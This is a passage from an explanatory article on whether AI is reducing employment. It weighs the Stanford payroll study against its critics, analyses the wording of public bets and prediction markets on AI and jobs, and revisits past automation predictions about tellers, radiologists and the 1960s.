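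If 8% of this age group had been unemployed and every lost job had added one unemployed person, the unemployment rate would have risen by just under two percentage points. Fairlie and Wu were therefore looking for a much smaller effect than the Stanford headline suggests.

Comparing employment with a trend gives a different number from counting the actual fall. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic path. The actual fall since April 2023 was about 700,000. The larger figure includes jobs that employers would have added if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 trend, and nobody can check whether it would have. The researchers mention interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes.

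### Other choices that change the answer

Employment can fall without unemployment rising when the people affected have never had a job. A student who would once have gone straight from college into an analyst job may now enroll in a master's program. The occupation then has one fewer worker, but unemployment is no higher. The Dallas Fed found that most of the decline in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI came from fewer people moving directly from outside the workforce into jobs. Layoffs and slower job finding among the unemployed mattered less.

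The Dallas Fed was explaining lower employment, while Kaymak, who emphasizes slower job finding, was explaining higher unemployment. Their accounts therefore need not conflict.

Unemployment rates by occupation also leave out many of the people the dispute is about. The household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted in any occupation. Fairlie and Wu avoid this problem by grouping people by age and education, but their graduates include nurses and teachers as well as programmers.

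The findings on unemployment are harder to reconcile. SIEPR reports that unemployment has been rising no faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, while Kaymak finds that it has risen more where exposure is higher. The difference could come from the exposure score, the cutoff for a highly exposed occupation or the months compared. Rerunning both analyses while matching these choices one at a time would show which of them matter.

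The age band has a large effect on the Stanford estimate. In the sample of firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues can follow back to 2018, employment in the most exposed fifth changed as follows, relative to the least exposed fifth, between November 2022 and June 2026:

| Age | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −18% |
| 26–30 | −5% |
| 31–34 | −1% |
| 35–40 | 0% |

Only the first figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The same records would have shown a much smaller effect if the question had been about workers under 35.

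The result depends less on which general exposure score the researchers use than on whether people use AI to do a task for them or to help them do it. With five alternative scores, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations was still 10% to 13% lower than in November 2022. The researchers used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations to compare the two kinds of use. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, a substantial but not extreme difference, had about 10% weaker employment growth among their youngest workers. The measure of AI use that helps workers do a task had no clear relationship with the youngest workers' employment.

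Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, has fallen 30 points since mid-2020 and 18 points since November 2022. The choice of starting date matters less than that difference suggests. Relative employment had risen by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, so much of the longer decline only reversed that boom. The other 17 points took it below its pre-pandemic level.

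The foreign studies differed in design too. Humlum and Vestergaard mainly compared people who already had jobs, so their result is little evidence about people who were never hired. Their data also end in 2024, before much of the widening in the American data. The French finding that hiring fell while headcount held up fits an early hiring slowdown. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown, although exposed jobs could still have done worse.

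### Whether the decline started too early

The most common objection to the Stanford result is about timing. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out. Job postings for the most exposed occupations peaked in March or April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed the higher rates for the decline. On this view, the fall in employment after November 2022 is the delayed result of a hiring freeze that had already begun. Such a freeze would quickly reduce employment in an age band of only four years, because workers who age out of the band aren't replaced.

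Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the two groups of occupations were on different paths before ChatGPT. They reply that the most exposed occupations had already returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. If the decline had only been the end of a boom, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates stabilized and then fell.

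This is a good answer to the claim that firms were just correcting their pandemic hiring. It is weaker against Deming's argument, because whatever started the decline before ChatGPT's release could also have kept it going afterward. Remote work, for example, continued after interest rates peaked.

Other evidence on timing weakens the AI explanation less than critics suggest. Employ America argues that recent graduates were losing ground years before generative AI. Their employment rate's lead over that of all workers peaked at 12.1 percentage points in summer 2021 and had shrunk by 0.6 points when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. It shrank by another point in the following year. By these figures, the decline began before ChatGPT's release but roughly doubled in speed afterward.

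### Remote work

Deming thinks remote work is a better explanation, and other researchers have found support for it. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study compared occupations by whether people can do them remotely. Associated Press' *Young and unemployed?* (2026) reports that the study identified remote work as the key driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates, and OPB reports that the study found AI did not explain the rise. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher where more remote work was available.

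Remote work explains little of the decline in the Stanford data. Controlling for the share of job postings that offer remote or hybrid work reduces the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers from 18% to 15%. Controlling instead for a simpler measure, whether a job can be done from home, leaves the estimate at 17%. The decline also appears in jobs that people mostly can't do from home but that AI could affect, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks.

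AI and remote work are hard to separate as explanations because they apply to nearly the same jobs. Among the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, people can do only two from home. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained the falling share of juniors among new hires better than AI did, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues got the opposite result when they applied the same equation to the ADP data. In that data, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI had a junior share 1.5 percentage points lower in 2025, relative to 2019, while remote work had no negative effect. The results may differ partly because Brynjolfsson's team identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used seniority of role.

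The tellers and receptionists are probably the best evidence that remote work is not the full explanation, though it could still be a partial cause. The studies on remote work mostly measure unemployment among graduates, which the Stanford payroll data cannot show.

### Education and the slow job market

The Stanford estimate falls by half when the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation, a larger drop than any of their other controls produces. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI. A critic could say something is wrong with the market for graduates in general, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their education.

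However, poorer college education can't explain why the pattern is clear in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. In these occupations, employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30.

EPI's *Class of 2026* makes a related argument from unemployment, which has risen for young people both with and without degrees. EPI takes this as a sign that AI is probably not driving the weakness, since graduates are much more likely to work in exposed occupations. But many customer service and clerical workers without degrees are also highly exposed, so the comparison better supports the narrower claim that AI is not the only cause.

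A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt exposed occupations most, even if AI had no effect. Employers in 2025 and 2026 were hiring few people and laying off few. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers enter at 22 or later, the ages the Stanford study follows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap is similar in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the younger sample is small and its figures fluctuate.

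The geography of the decline is consistent with AI as a cause, but also with other explanations. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the labor force, and fell least in the states that use it least. By region, the decline was 21% in the West and 7% in the South. But states with heavy AI use are also likely to have more technology companies and more remote work. Removing technology firms from the national data made the decline only slightly smaller, so a slump in that industry is not enough to explain it.

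### Whether ADP's customers represent the country

The comparison with a large government survey does more damage to the Stanford result than the arguments about interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey, which is far larger than the monthly one. They report the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for the youngest workers:

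| Sector | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13% | −2% |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23% | −21% |
| Education, health and public administration | −7% | +25% |

The 95% range for the survey's overall figure runs from −5.5% to +1.1%, which is consistent with no gap. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP data, barely changes the result.

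Part of the difference may come from the survey. The Census Bureau revised its population estimates for 2024 to improve its count of immigrants, and it advises against comparing totals across years. Counting respondents without the population weights widens the survey's gap to about −5%, which is still much smaller than ADP's −13%.

The two sources agree closely on white-collar industries, so the decline there is unlikely to be a result of which firms use ADP. Applying the 19% to the whole country is much less safe, because ADP's sample contains few firms with under ten employees, and some young people may have found jobs at small firms or start-ups that it misses. The overall survey comparison also stops in 2024, while the ADP gap has kept growing. A new comparison with later survey data would be more useful than another estimate from payrolls alone.

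### Two questions for August 2025

The first question could have been about whether the Stanford gap would last:

"In the Stanford team's ADP data, will the employment gap for workers aged 22–25 be at least two percentage points wider in June 2026 than in July 2025? The gap is the percentage by which employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI is below the level it would have reached if it had changed at the same rate as employment in the other three fifths since November 2022. The team must calculate the gap the same way for both months."

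If the decline was a correction after the pandemic, the gap should have leveled off, but if AI was the cause, it should have grown as more firms adopted the technology. The gap went from 15% to 19%, so the answer is Yes. That counts against the correction explanation, but remote work could also have kept widening the gap.

The clause about the method is necessary because job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the team has changed how it fills them in. In August 2025, the two sides would also have needed the researchers to promise to publish the result. They could now name the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* as the resolution source.

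A different measure would have produced a different winner. The first version of the paper emphasized comparisons within firms. Under that version's sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth has since shrunk by more than half and is no longer statistically significant, while the decline for the next fifth has grown from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. A question about whether the within-firm decline would widen by two log points would have resolved No for the most exposed fifth and Yes for the next.

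The other question could have tested whether graduates as a whole were having more trouble finding work:

Will the unemployment rate of US graduates aged 22–25 who are no longer studying be higher in June–August 2026 than in the previous four summers, with a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level? The household survey's public data settle the question.

Based on Fairlie and Wu's results, the answer is no. Both answers can be correct because the first question is about a gap between occupations and the second is about a total.

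The No is only limited evidence that unemployment didn't rise, because a significance test on a small sample can miss a real increase. If about 4 million such graduates are in the labor force, the household survey reaches roughly 1,200 of them in a month. With unemployment at 8%, the margin of error for that month is about 1.5 percentage points either way. Combining three summer months narrows it only slightly, since the survey interviews many of the same households again. The test could easily have missed a rise of one percentage point, or about 40,000 more unemployed graduates.

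## Writing the fine print: lessons from bets and markets

The need for a clause requiring a research team to calculate a gap the same way twice becomes clearer when someone bets on the result. People have already staked money or reputation on claims about AI and jobs in several public bets and markets. In one of them, the threshold was listed incorrectly, so the exchange promised to pay both sides if the result fell in a certain range.

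### Seventeen conditions on one day

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy within three years. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and is a co-author of *AI 2027*. *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a market on the play-money trading site Manifold, lists the offer's 17 conditions, seven of which are about jobs and pay. DeBoer wins only if all 17 are true on February 14, 2029.

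| DeBoer needs this to be true | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is 18% or lower | Which month's rate counts |
| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labor force | Which month's rate counts |
| No "BLS occupational category" has lost half its jobs | Which categories, survey and dates |
| Employment in professional and business services has fallen by 35% or less | Whether to adjust for the season |
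| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by 45% or less | Who is a consultant, since no official occupation has that name |
| Real median pay in computer and mathematical occupations has fallen by 60% or less | Which price index to use |
| Graduates' median earnings are at least 30% above those of people with only a high school diploma | Hourly, weekly or yearly earnings |

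The condition about occupational categories is the weakest. Traders on Manifold disagreed about whether "category" meant one of the major groups, such as office and administrative support, or a detailed occupation, such as interpreters and translators. There are 23 major groups, and one of Kling's readers put the smallest at about 1 million workers. None is likely to lose half its workers in three years. There are more than 800 detailed occupations, so chance or reclassification alone could easily make one appear to lose half its workers.

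Other critics noticed the same problem. Kling's *AI and the Economy* warned that deBoer could lose because some small category went from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. *zeshen's Shortform* sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* priced this condition at 71%, the lowest of its 17 conditions. The others ranged from 78% to 92%.

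A price like that combines a forecast of the labor market with a guess about the wording, and nobody can separate the two from the price alone. Suppose traders gave the condition a 95% chance of holding for major groups and a 40% chance for detailed occupations. A price of 71% would then mean that they saw a 44% chance that the detailed reading would be used to settle the question.

One of deBoer's readers proposed counting only categories with at least 1 million jobs. That minimum fits deBoer's claim, which is about the whole economy, but it would exclude most of the occupations people worry about, including translators and computer programmers. A minimum of 50,000 jobs would be better for a bet about whether AI can wipe out an occupation.

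The settlement date causes another problem. By February 14, 2029, the Bureau of Labor Statistics will have published the unemployment rate for January, but its latest OEWS estimates will probably be for May 2027. Those estimates pool six survey panels, from November 2024 to May 2027, and three predate the offer. If all panels count equally, an occupation that lost all its jobs the day after deBoer made the offer would appear to have lost only half of them. Even that loss would barely break the condition, yet sampling error could easily do so in an occupation with a few hundred workers.

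The starting point is unclear too. The latest OEWS estimates available in February 2026 were for May 2024, so comparing the latest figures on each date would include job losses from before the bet. Yearly averages by occupation from the household survey come out soon enough to settle the bet on time, but the survey's sample is too small to give reliable figures for most occupations.

### Keeping other disasters out of a bet

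Many readers thought an unemployment limit of 18% made the bet too easy for deBoer. He replied that unemployment had reached 15% during the pandemic, and that people who expect AI to put huge numbers out of work should not find 18% extreme. He had struggled to find limits that a disaster unrelated to AI would not cross.

DeBoer's critics had a point as well. Under his terms, he could still win if unemployment reached 17%. One Manifold trader called the wager self-contradictory because deBoer could win despite unprecedented changes that fell just inside the limits, but lose over a single occupation in an otherwise normal economy.

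DeBoer could have protected himself with a much lower limit, such as average unemployment below 10% in 2028. No recession since 1948 has pushed the annual average that high, and the limit would still have been a serious test of mass unemployment. His fixed settlement date already gives him some protection, because a short spike in 2027 would not count.

One of Kling's readers suggested excluding economic catastrophes not mostly due to AI, but then somebody would have to judge what caused the catastrophe. A bet from August 2026 handles a similar problem by choosing a better measurement. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person bet against them. The growth has to be relative to the previous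 peak. If output per person fell from 100 to 80 in a depression and recovered to 100 the next year, that 25% growth would not count because output had only returned to its old level.

According to deBoer, Alexander turned down the three-year bet and preferred a ten-year version, which the two then discussed. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, apart from the problem with categories, but expected many or all of the limits to fail within six to eight years. Because the bet lasted only three years, Kling could take deBoer's side while disagreeing with him about AI.

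### What happens if the data become unreliable

On May 19, 2025, Vasco Grilo, who often bets against fast AI progress, made a simpler bet with David Manheim, a forecaster with the company Good Judgment. Manheim pays Grilo $1,000 if US unemployment in 2027 stays at or below 8%, and Grilo pays Manheim $2,000 if it goes higher. Grilo has made a similar public offer that uses the average of the monthly rates for 2027, which would stop one bad month from deciding the result.

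Someone who risks $2,000 to win $1,000 breaks even with a two-thirds chance of winning:

2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 1,000) = 67%

Grilo should therefore think the chance of unemployment above 8% is less than a third, and Manheim should think it is more. The odds don't reveal either person's actual estimate. Grilo's median forecast for 2027 was about 4%, so he may have considered 8% very unlikely. Manheim thought the odds were close to fair and mainly wanted to put his pessimism on record. His reasons included US economic policy and the risk of a recession as well as AI, so a win for him would not show that AI had caused the unemployment. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, so it would have to more than double very soon for him to win.

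The bet names FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, as its source. FRED republishes the unemployment rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so any problem at the bureau would also affect the FRED series. After Grilo and Manheim had agreed to the bet, a reader asked what would happen if no reliable data existed when the bet came due. Grilo answered that the FRED figure would decide the bet even if it was unreliable, and that they had not discussed what to do if FRED had no figure. Manheim expected that if the government stopped collecting the data for political reasons, they would choose an arbiter or call the bet off. Grilo was willing to do that if both of them agreed that the rate's reliability or definition had changed significantly.

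This may work between two people who trust each other, but it postpones the decision until both know who is winning. Suppose the published rate averages 7% in 2027, but Manheim believes officials have manipulated it and the true rate is 9%. Grilo would give up $1,000 in winnings by agreeing to call off the bet. They could have chosen an arbiter in May 2025 without either of them giving up winnings.

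### Two markets on layoffs

Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on future events with real money, has a market on whether there will be more technology layoffs in 2026 than in 2025. Kalshi first listed a threshold of 494,000 layoffs and later corrected it to 447,000, according to the rules shown in ClearMarket's *Will there be more tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025?* (2026), a page on a website that tracks prediction markets.

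The correction hurt anyone who had bet on No. If the count came to 470,000 layoffs, a No bet would have won under the old threshold but would lose under the new one. Kalshi therefore promised that if the final count falls between the two thresholds, it will pay $1, the full value of a winning contract, to everyone who held a position at 5 p.m. Eastern time on March 13, 2026. This is fair to both sides, but it is possible only because a company is willing to bear the cost, and two friends who found such an error in their own bet would have nobody to do that.

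A fixed threshold can also become wrong when the data behind it are revised. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics later raises the 2025 total from 447,000 to 460,000, a 2026 total of 450,000 would still give a Yes, even though layoffs had fallen. The writer has to decide whether the question is about exceeding a fixed number or the previous year's total.

The title is also misleading, because the rules count layoffs in the "information sector". This official category includes software publishers, web search companies and data centers, but also telephone companies, newspapers, broadcasters, film studios and cinemas. It leaves out chipmakers, which belong to manufacturing, and companies that write custom software, which belong to professional and technical services. JOLTS, the source of the numbers, counts the end of a short-term job as a layoff, so film crews finishing a production may add a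 lot to the total, and a busy year in Hollywood could raise it even if no technology company dismissed anyone.

The rules are better on seasonal adjustment. They use an unadjusted series, which suits a full-year total because each season occurs once. Solflare's *More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025?*, a trading page for the same market, adds a ban on trading by employees of the agencies that supply the data and by anyone with relevant unpublished information. Private bets that depend on a research team's next paper need this rule too.

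Another Kalshi market asked whether AI would be the top reason for job cuts in the Challenger report for May 2026. Its rules, as given in ClearMarket's *Will AI be the #1 reason for job cuts in May?* (2026), cover most of what could go wrong:

- The row labeled "Artificial Intelligence" decides the answer, so cuts under a similar label do not count.
- Only the column for May matters, not the total for the year so far.
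- A tie for first place gives a Yes.
- The first published report is final, even if Challenger corrects it later.
- If the table is missing, Kalshi uses the most comparable table or statement from Challenger, and if there is none, the answer is No.

The rule for missing data is clear but favors one side. If there were a 5% chance that Challenger would publish no reasons, and a 70% chance that AI would rank first if it did, the contract would be worth 66.5 cents instead of 70. Refunding everyone when the data is missing would avoid this. The listing also names the Bureau of Labor Statistics' jobs report as the source, although that report has no data on employers' reasons for cuts. The detailed rules make the intention obvious, but a contract should name only one source.

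Even perfect rules would not make this a good measure of AI's effect, because AI can also rank first when employers cite other reasons less often.

### The same words, different thresholds

Two Manifold markets about AI and "50% of jobs" define that phrase differently. One equates it with a labor force participation rate of 46.9%, the other with 31.3%. Participation was 62.6% in 2025, so the first threshold is a fall of a quarter and the second a fall of half, a difference of about 43 million people. A trader who compared the two prices without reading the rules might conclude that opinions had changed or that one market was badly mispriced.

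Participation is also the wrong measure of job losses, because it would not fall if half of all workers lost their jobs and kept looking for work.

Market creators sometimes decide the hardest part of a question themselves. A set of predictions for 2026 on Manifold (2025) includes US unemployment reaching 10% "due in part to AI", and the creator judges whether that happened. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate, but traders also have to predict whether the creator will consider AI a partial cause, and "in part" could mean 1% or 49%.

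These disputes arise even when real money is at stake. One of Kling's readers described what happened in February 2026, when only the Department of Homeland Security shut down. Kalshi apparently counted this as a government shutdown. Polymarket, a rival exchange, had tied its question to a federal website that reports whether government offices are open, and the price of Yes collapsed there as traders came to expect a No. Both rules had seemed adequate when a shutdown meant that most of the government closed.

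### Model wording

The table gives clauses for a repaired version of one of deBoer's conditions: "Will average monthly employment in US professional and business services be at least 10% lower in 2029 than in 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll survey?"

| Issue | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Data vintage | Take the figures for both years from the release that first includes December 2029. Ignore later revisions. |
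| Seasonal adjustment | Use the figures without seasonal adjustment. |
| Missing months | If a month is missing from either year, leave that month out of both. If more than three are missing, use the replacement source. |
| Reclassification | If the Bureau changes which businesses belong to the industry, use its recalculated figures for 2026. If it publishes none, the arbiter estimates the effect of the change and removes it. |
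| Discontinued series | The replacement source is the Bureau's unemployment-insurance count. Use the percentage change in that count for the same industry from 2026 to 2029. |
| Doubts about quality | The published figures stand unless the Bureau withdraws them. If it does, use the replacement source. |
| Ties and rounding | Round the change to one decimal place. A fall of exactly 10.0% counts as Yes. |
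| Conflicting text | If the title and these rules differ, the rules apply. |
| Arbiter | Person A decides anything these rules do not cover, within 30 days. Person B takes over if A is unavailable. Neither may have a stake in the result. |
| Annulment | If these rules give no answer by December 31, 2030, the bet is void and both sides keep their money. |

The vintage clause requires both figures to come from one release because the Bureau corrects its payroll estimates every year. Suppose it first reports an average of 22.5 million jobs for 2026, later corrects this to 22.2 million, and reports 20.1 million for 2029. The first published figures show a fall of 10.7%, which gives a Yes, while figures from the same release show a fall of 9.5%, which gives a No. Using the same release is better because part of the larger fall is only a correction. For a question about a single level, such as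 an unemployment rate of 8%, the first published figure is simpler.

Reclassification is a realistic risk because the federal government revises its list of industries every five years, and the next revision is due in 2027. For a question about an occupation, a clause on reclassification should require the arbiter to compare the smallest group of occupations that covers the same jobs in both years.

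The replacement source has to supply a percentage change, not a level. Different surveys count different people, so dividing a 2029 figure from one source by a 2026 figure from another could show a large fall that never happened.

Someone who fears political interference, as Manheim did, may not want to depend on the Bureau to withdraw bad figures. The unemployment-insurance count comes from the same agency, so that person could ask for a private replacement source, such as ADP's public report, and let the arbiter decide when to use it. This gives the arbiter more power, so both sides should agree on what evidence would justify the switch. Annulment should depend on a plain fact, such as whether a figure has been published by a given date, because the losing side will always have a reason to call the data unreliable.

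### Why long-dated markets attract little money

A well-worded market's price can still be a poor forecast, because buying a contract usually means paying now and waiting until the question resolves. Suppose a contract pays $1 if unemployment passes 10%, and every trader thinks the chance is 2%. If a Yes costs 10 cents, a No costs 90 cents and is worth 98 cents on average, a return of about 9%. That is attractive if the question resolves in one year. Over five years it is less than 2% a year, so traders would do better in a savings account paying 4% and have little reason to correct the price.

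With p as the true probability, r as the interest rate and T as the number of years, buying No beats a savings account only if the price of Yes is above:

1 − (1 − p) ÷ (1 + r)^T

| Years until the answer | Price of Yes that traders have no reason to correct, if the true chance is 2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 6 cents |
| 3 | Up to 13 cents |
| 5 | Up to 19 cents |
| 10 | Up to 34 cents |

A five-year question can therefore trade at 15 cents even when traders generally believe the event almost certainly won't happen. The Manifold prices for deBoer's conditions may show this effect. In April 2026 traders gave an 89% chance that unemployment would be 18% or lower in February 2029, which implies an 11% chance of a rate far above any since 1948. A trader certain that unemployment would not go above 18% would have earned only about 4% a year by betting on it. Manifold's play money earns no bank interest,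 but traders can use it instead in markets that settle sooner.

Private bets avoid this cost if neither side has to deposit its stake. In the growth bet, the skeptics put up $240,000 against $60,000, so the other side breaks even if explosive growth has a 20% chance. If the skeptics had to deposit their money until the end of 2033, they would earn about 3% a year even if they were certain to win. Without a deposit, they can keep their money invested, but each side has to trust that the other will still pay after more than seven years.

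A short wait doesn't guarantee much trading either. By June 3, 2026, ClearMarket showed $27.9 million of trading in Kalshi's technology layoffs market, which was due to resolve in March 2027. The market on Challenger's reasons had eight days left and had attracted only about $21,000.

A sponsor can subsidize a market in two main ways, which solve different problems. One is to pay interest on the money traders have tied up. If the rate matches a savings account, traders no longer lose interest by waiting, so correcting a wrong price becomes worthwhile however far off the settlement date is. On $100,000 of open contracts, paying 4% a year for five years would cost the sponsor about $21,700. Kalshi introduced interest on open positions in 2024.

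The other is to fund an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell. In a common design by the economist Robin Hanson, the sponsor chooses a number b, and the most it can lose on a Yes-or-No question that starts at 50% is b × ln 2. If b is $10,000, the sponsor can lose at most $6,931. Someone who knows that the true chance is 2% and finds the price of Yes at 10% can buy No until the price of Yes falls to 2%. The purchases cost about $16,100 and earn an average profit of about $510, or 3%.

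Doubling b doubles the profit but also the money the trader has to tie up, so the return is still 3%. An automated trader therefore does little to compensate people for a five-year wait. A larger b does make research more worthwhile, because a $510 profit may not pay for a week spent studying hiring data, while $5,100 might. A long-dated market on an obscure occupation probably needs both subsidies.

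Subsidies can't remove every distortion. Manheim noted that his bet was also a hedge, because the money would be worth more to him if the economy did badly. Office workers who fear for their jobs might pay 12 cents for a contract with a 10% chance of paying out, just as they pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back. Wealthy people who expect an AI boom may care less about winning a bet on it. As one of Kling's readers pointed out, if Alexander owned shares, a boom large enough to win him the bet would probably earn him far more than deBoer's $5,000.

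## How earlier automation claims would have resolved

The best-known claims about automation did not specify what would settle them. Enough time has passed to write questions that would, and to look up most of the answers. A writer who knows the outcome can easily pick a question that gives the answer they want, so it is fairer to try several readings of each claim. The table gives one question for each reading.

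| Claim | A question it suggests | Answer | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s: automation threatens full employment | Will unemployment be higher in 1969 than in 1961? | No, 3.5% against 6.7% | A deadline |
| 2011: bank customers use machines instead of tellers | Will the US have fewer tellers in 2025 than in 2006? | Yes, 44% fewer | A deadline and a named technology |
| 2012: self-driving cars will be widely available within five years | Will the number of heavy-truck drivers fall between 2008 and 2018? | No, it rose 9% | Any link to jobs |
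| 2013: 47% of US jobs are at high risk | Will the US have 47% fewer jobs in 2033 than in 2013? | Not due yet, but jobs have increased | Whether "at risk" means lost |
| 2013: telemarketing is among the easiest jobs to automate | Will telemarketing jobs halve between 2008 and 2018? | Yes, down 51% | The cause |
| 2016: people should stop training radiologists | Will the US have fewer radiologists in 2026 than in 2016? | Very probably No | Whether better software means fewer doctors |

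### The 1960s debate

In February 1962 President John F. Kennedy called full employment the major domestic challenge of the decade, "at a time when automation, of course, is replacing men". Two years later a group of scholars and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, warned that production would need "progressively less human labor". Neither gave a number or a deadline. Congress held hearings and a presidential commission wrote a multivolume report, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics article on occupations at risk from automation. The issue faded when unemployment fell to 3.5% in the late 1960s.

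The warning was wrong with a deadline of 1969, but would have seemed right with a deadline of 1975, because unemployment was above 8% all that year after the oil embargo. Something similar had happened after 1927, when the Secretary of Labor, James Davis, asked whether the machine was "giving us a permanent jobless class", a line that another Bureau of Labor Statistics article quotes. Six years later about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, but the cause was the Depression.

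The unemployment rate also did not reflect much of what was changing in the 1960s. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that the structure of the job market changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. Occupations were therefore changing faster in the 1960s, when jobs were plentiful, than they did when personal computers and the internet spread.

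### Cash machines and bank tellers

In June 2011 President Barack Obama said that businesses had learned to manage with far fewer workers. At a bank, he said, "you use an ATM, you don't go to a bank teller". Economists replied with data collected by James Bessen. According to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), the number of tellers held steady and then rose slightly as cash machines spread. By Bessen's figures, an average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them. Together, these changes would leave 93% of the original teller jobs (13 ÷ 20 × 1.43 = 0.93), so the new branches made up for most of the losses.

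Bank tellers became the standard example of workers whose jobs survive automation. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* contrasts them with travel agents. There were almost 270,000 travel agents in 1990, and booking websites have since eliminated more than four in five of those jobs.

The example no longer works, because teller employment peaked in 2006, 37 years after the first US cash machine, and was 43% lower by 2024, according to New Bearings, a website that compiles official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* puts the number at 339,200 in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13% by 2035. People now deposit checks by phone, so banks are closing the branches that once kept tellers employed. The decline has also been faster than the Bureau forecast. In 2017 it expected a fall of about 8% by 2026, but Bankrate (2019) reports that the number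 had dropped by more than that within a year.

The answer therefore depends on the deadline and the threshold. "Will the US have fewer tellers in 2005 than in 1985?" resolves No, but the same question comparing 2025 with 2006 resolves Yes. "Will the number of tellers fall by half from its peak?" still resolves No in 2025, when the number is down 44%, but would resolve Yes by 2035 if the Bureau's projection is right.

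The choice of indicator also matters. While teller numbers were still holding up, the Cleveland Fed's *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997) observed that banking employment had dropped considerably over the previous decade. Morisi (1996) attributed the drop to bank failures and mergers, and possibly to cash machines.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. The ten-year deadline passed in the fall of 2026.

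The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about the quality of the software, and by that standard it was at least partly right. The Bureau's article on at-risk occupations mentions numerous papers in which AI matched or beat radiologists at interpreting images. In a forum thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one commenter proposed a stricter test, under which deep learning would have to be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, except where the law requires a doctor. Another replied that radiologists also perform image-guided procedures, which are much harder to automate.

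The advice was bad. A student who entered a US medical school in 2016 would have needed about nine years to become a radiologist, finishing around 2025, when radiologists' pay averaged $571,000 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026). A trainee doctor wrote in The New Republic that they know at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

The American Medical Association counted 36,493 radiologists in patient care in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019, a rise of 1.6%. Evidence for later years is patchier. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, but that is only one employer. A question about radiologists' share of all physicians would have resolved differently, because the share fell from 4.35% in 2016 to 4.26% in 2019. However, it had been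 falling since 2010, before AI could read scans well.

Hinton has since narrowed his claim. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. In a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he recalled predicting that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years. This differs from his original claim, which was that AI would do the work better than radiologists.

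### How 47% became 9%

In September 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization. They wrote that the occupations at risk could be automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". Seel points out in *The Work Ahead* that they also wrote that "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be" automated.

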